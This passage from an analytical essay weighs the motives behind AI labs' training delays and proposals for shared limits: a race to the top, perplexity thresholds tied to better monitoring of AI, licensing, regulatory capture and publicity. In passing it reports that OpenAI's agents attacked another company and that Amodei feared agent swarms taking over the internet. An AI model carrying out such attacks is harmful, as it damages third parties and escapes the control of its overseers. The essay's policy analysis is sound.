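Amodei also gives a reason to stay in front that has little to do with profit. He describes a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful lab's practices because job candidates and customers care about them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in them. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this account, so competition can sometimes make labs more careful.

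But the strategy works best for the leading lab, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. If he is sincere, Anthropic would have a motive to stay near the frontier even if it gave its profits away.

### Two proposals for a common limit

OpenAI's statement argues that a lab that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are slowing down too, so the labs need shared standards. This resembles the problem players face in an assurance game. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Labs would agree on how to measure progress and how much better they must become at monitoring AI before crossing each threshold.

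The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text; lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10. According to Diario TI, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

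Amodei would give those jobs to government agencies, or organisations they license, which would test models and could block their training as well as their release. If Congress passes this, it would be a much more serious constraint. An agreement with no inspector and no penalty might not hold even in an assurance game, because no lab could be confident that the others were keeping to it. OpenAI's proposal would be more convincing if outsiders could calculate the perplexity of the company's models.

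### Alarm, lawsuits, capture and publicity

The labs' leaders may simply be frightened. In September, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who believed that would have reason to move senior staff to safety work, but also to wait much longer than six weeks, unless he thought waiting alone would achieve little. Zvi complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't. If Anthropic extended the delay in January because its safeguards fell short, even after a rival had released a better model, that would be strong evidence of real alarm.

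Legal and reputational risk could produce the same pauses. OpenAI stopped training after its agents had attacked another company, a step that lawyers would have recommended. This explanation works less well for Anthropic, which says that no incident prompted its delay. Amodei, as quoted by Zvi, also argues that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with AI legislation. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would be more likely to oppose such liability. If legal risk is the main motive, the labs would lobby for limits on their liability, be most cautious about the kinds of accident that have already embarrassed them, and become less cautious as the public loses interest.

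The most common accusation against Anthropic is regulatory capture, meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks is a technology investor, so he has an interest in the matter too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a similar argument about the November essay in Freedom Bunker. He says that regulation for labs that can afford armies of lawyers lets established companies write the rules and keep others out.

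The strongest part of this argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $50 million audit would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Few companies of that size train frontier models, so the burden would fall mostly on the few that are trying to catch up. Zvi adds that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another "for real", which suggests that a large company can comply with reporting rules without changing much.

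Hot Air, an opinion site, makes a different version of the accusation, claiming that the outside evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and to effective altruism, so Amodei would in effect be putting his associates in charge of his competitors. Any such ties matter if these organisations can block a rival's model, though less so if a government picks and pays the evaluators.

Parts of Amodei's proposal would be odd choices for a company seeking regulatory capture. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas large companies usually prefer a single national rule that overrides state laws. He also wants regulators to be able to block models that a lab uses only internally, and Anthropic relies heavily on such models.

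The design of the speed limit matters more than the fact that Anthropic wants one. Stopping every lab on the same day would preserve the leader's lead, while stopping each lab when it reached a certain level of capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. The accusation would gain support if Anthropic lobbied for the first kind of limit, for expensive paperwork that applied to small developers, or for a licence that newcomers couldn't realistically get.

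Publicity is the simplest explanation, and Tech Trenches makes the best case for it. Anthropic presented as leadership something it had already disclosed as a risk. It chose the dates and will decide when its safeguards are good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. This doesn't mean the delay is fake, and publicity alone wouldn't have required moving more than 100 people. Anthropic could settle much of the doubt by writing down the standard it must meet before training begins and letting its embedded evaluators publish whether it did. If training starts on schedule in January and nobody outside the company can say what changed during the delay, the publicity explanation will look much more plausible.
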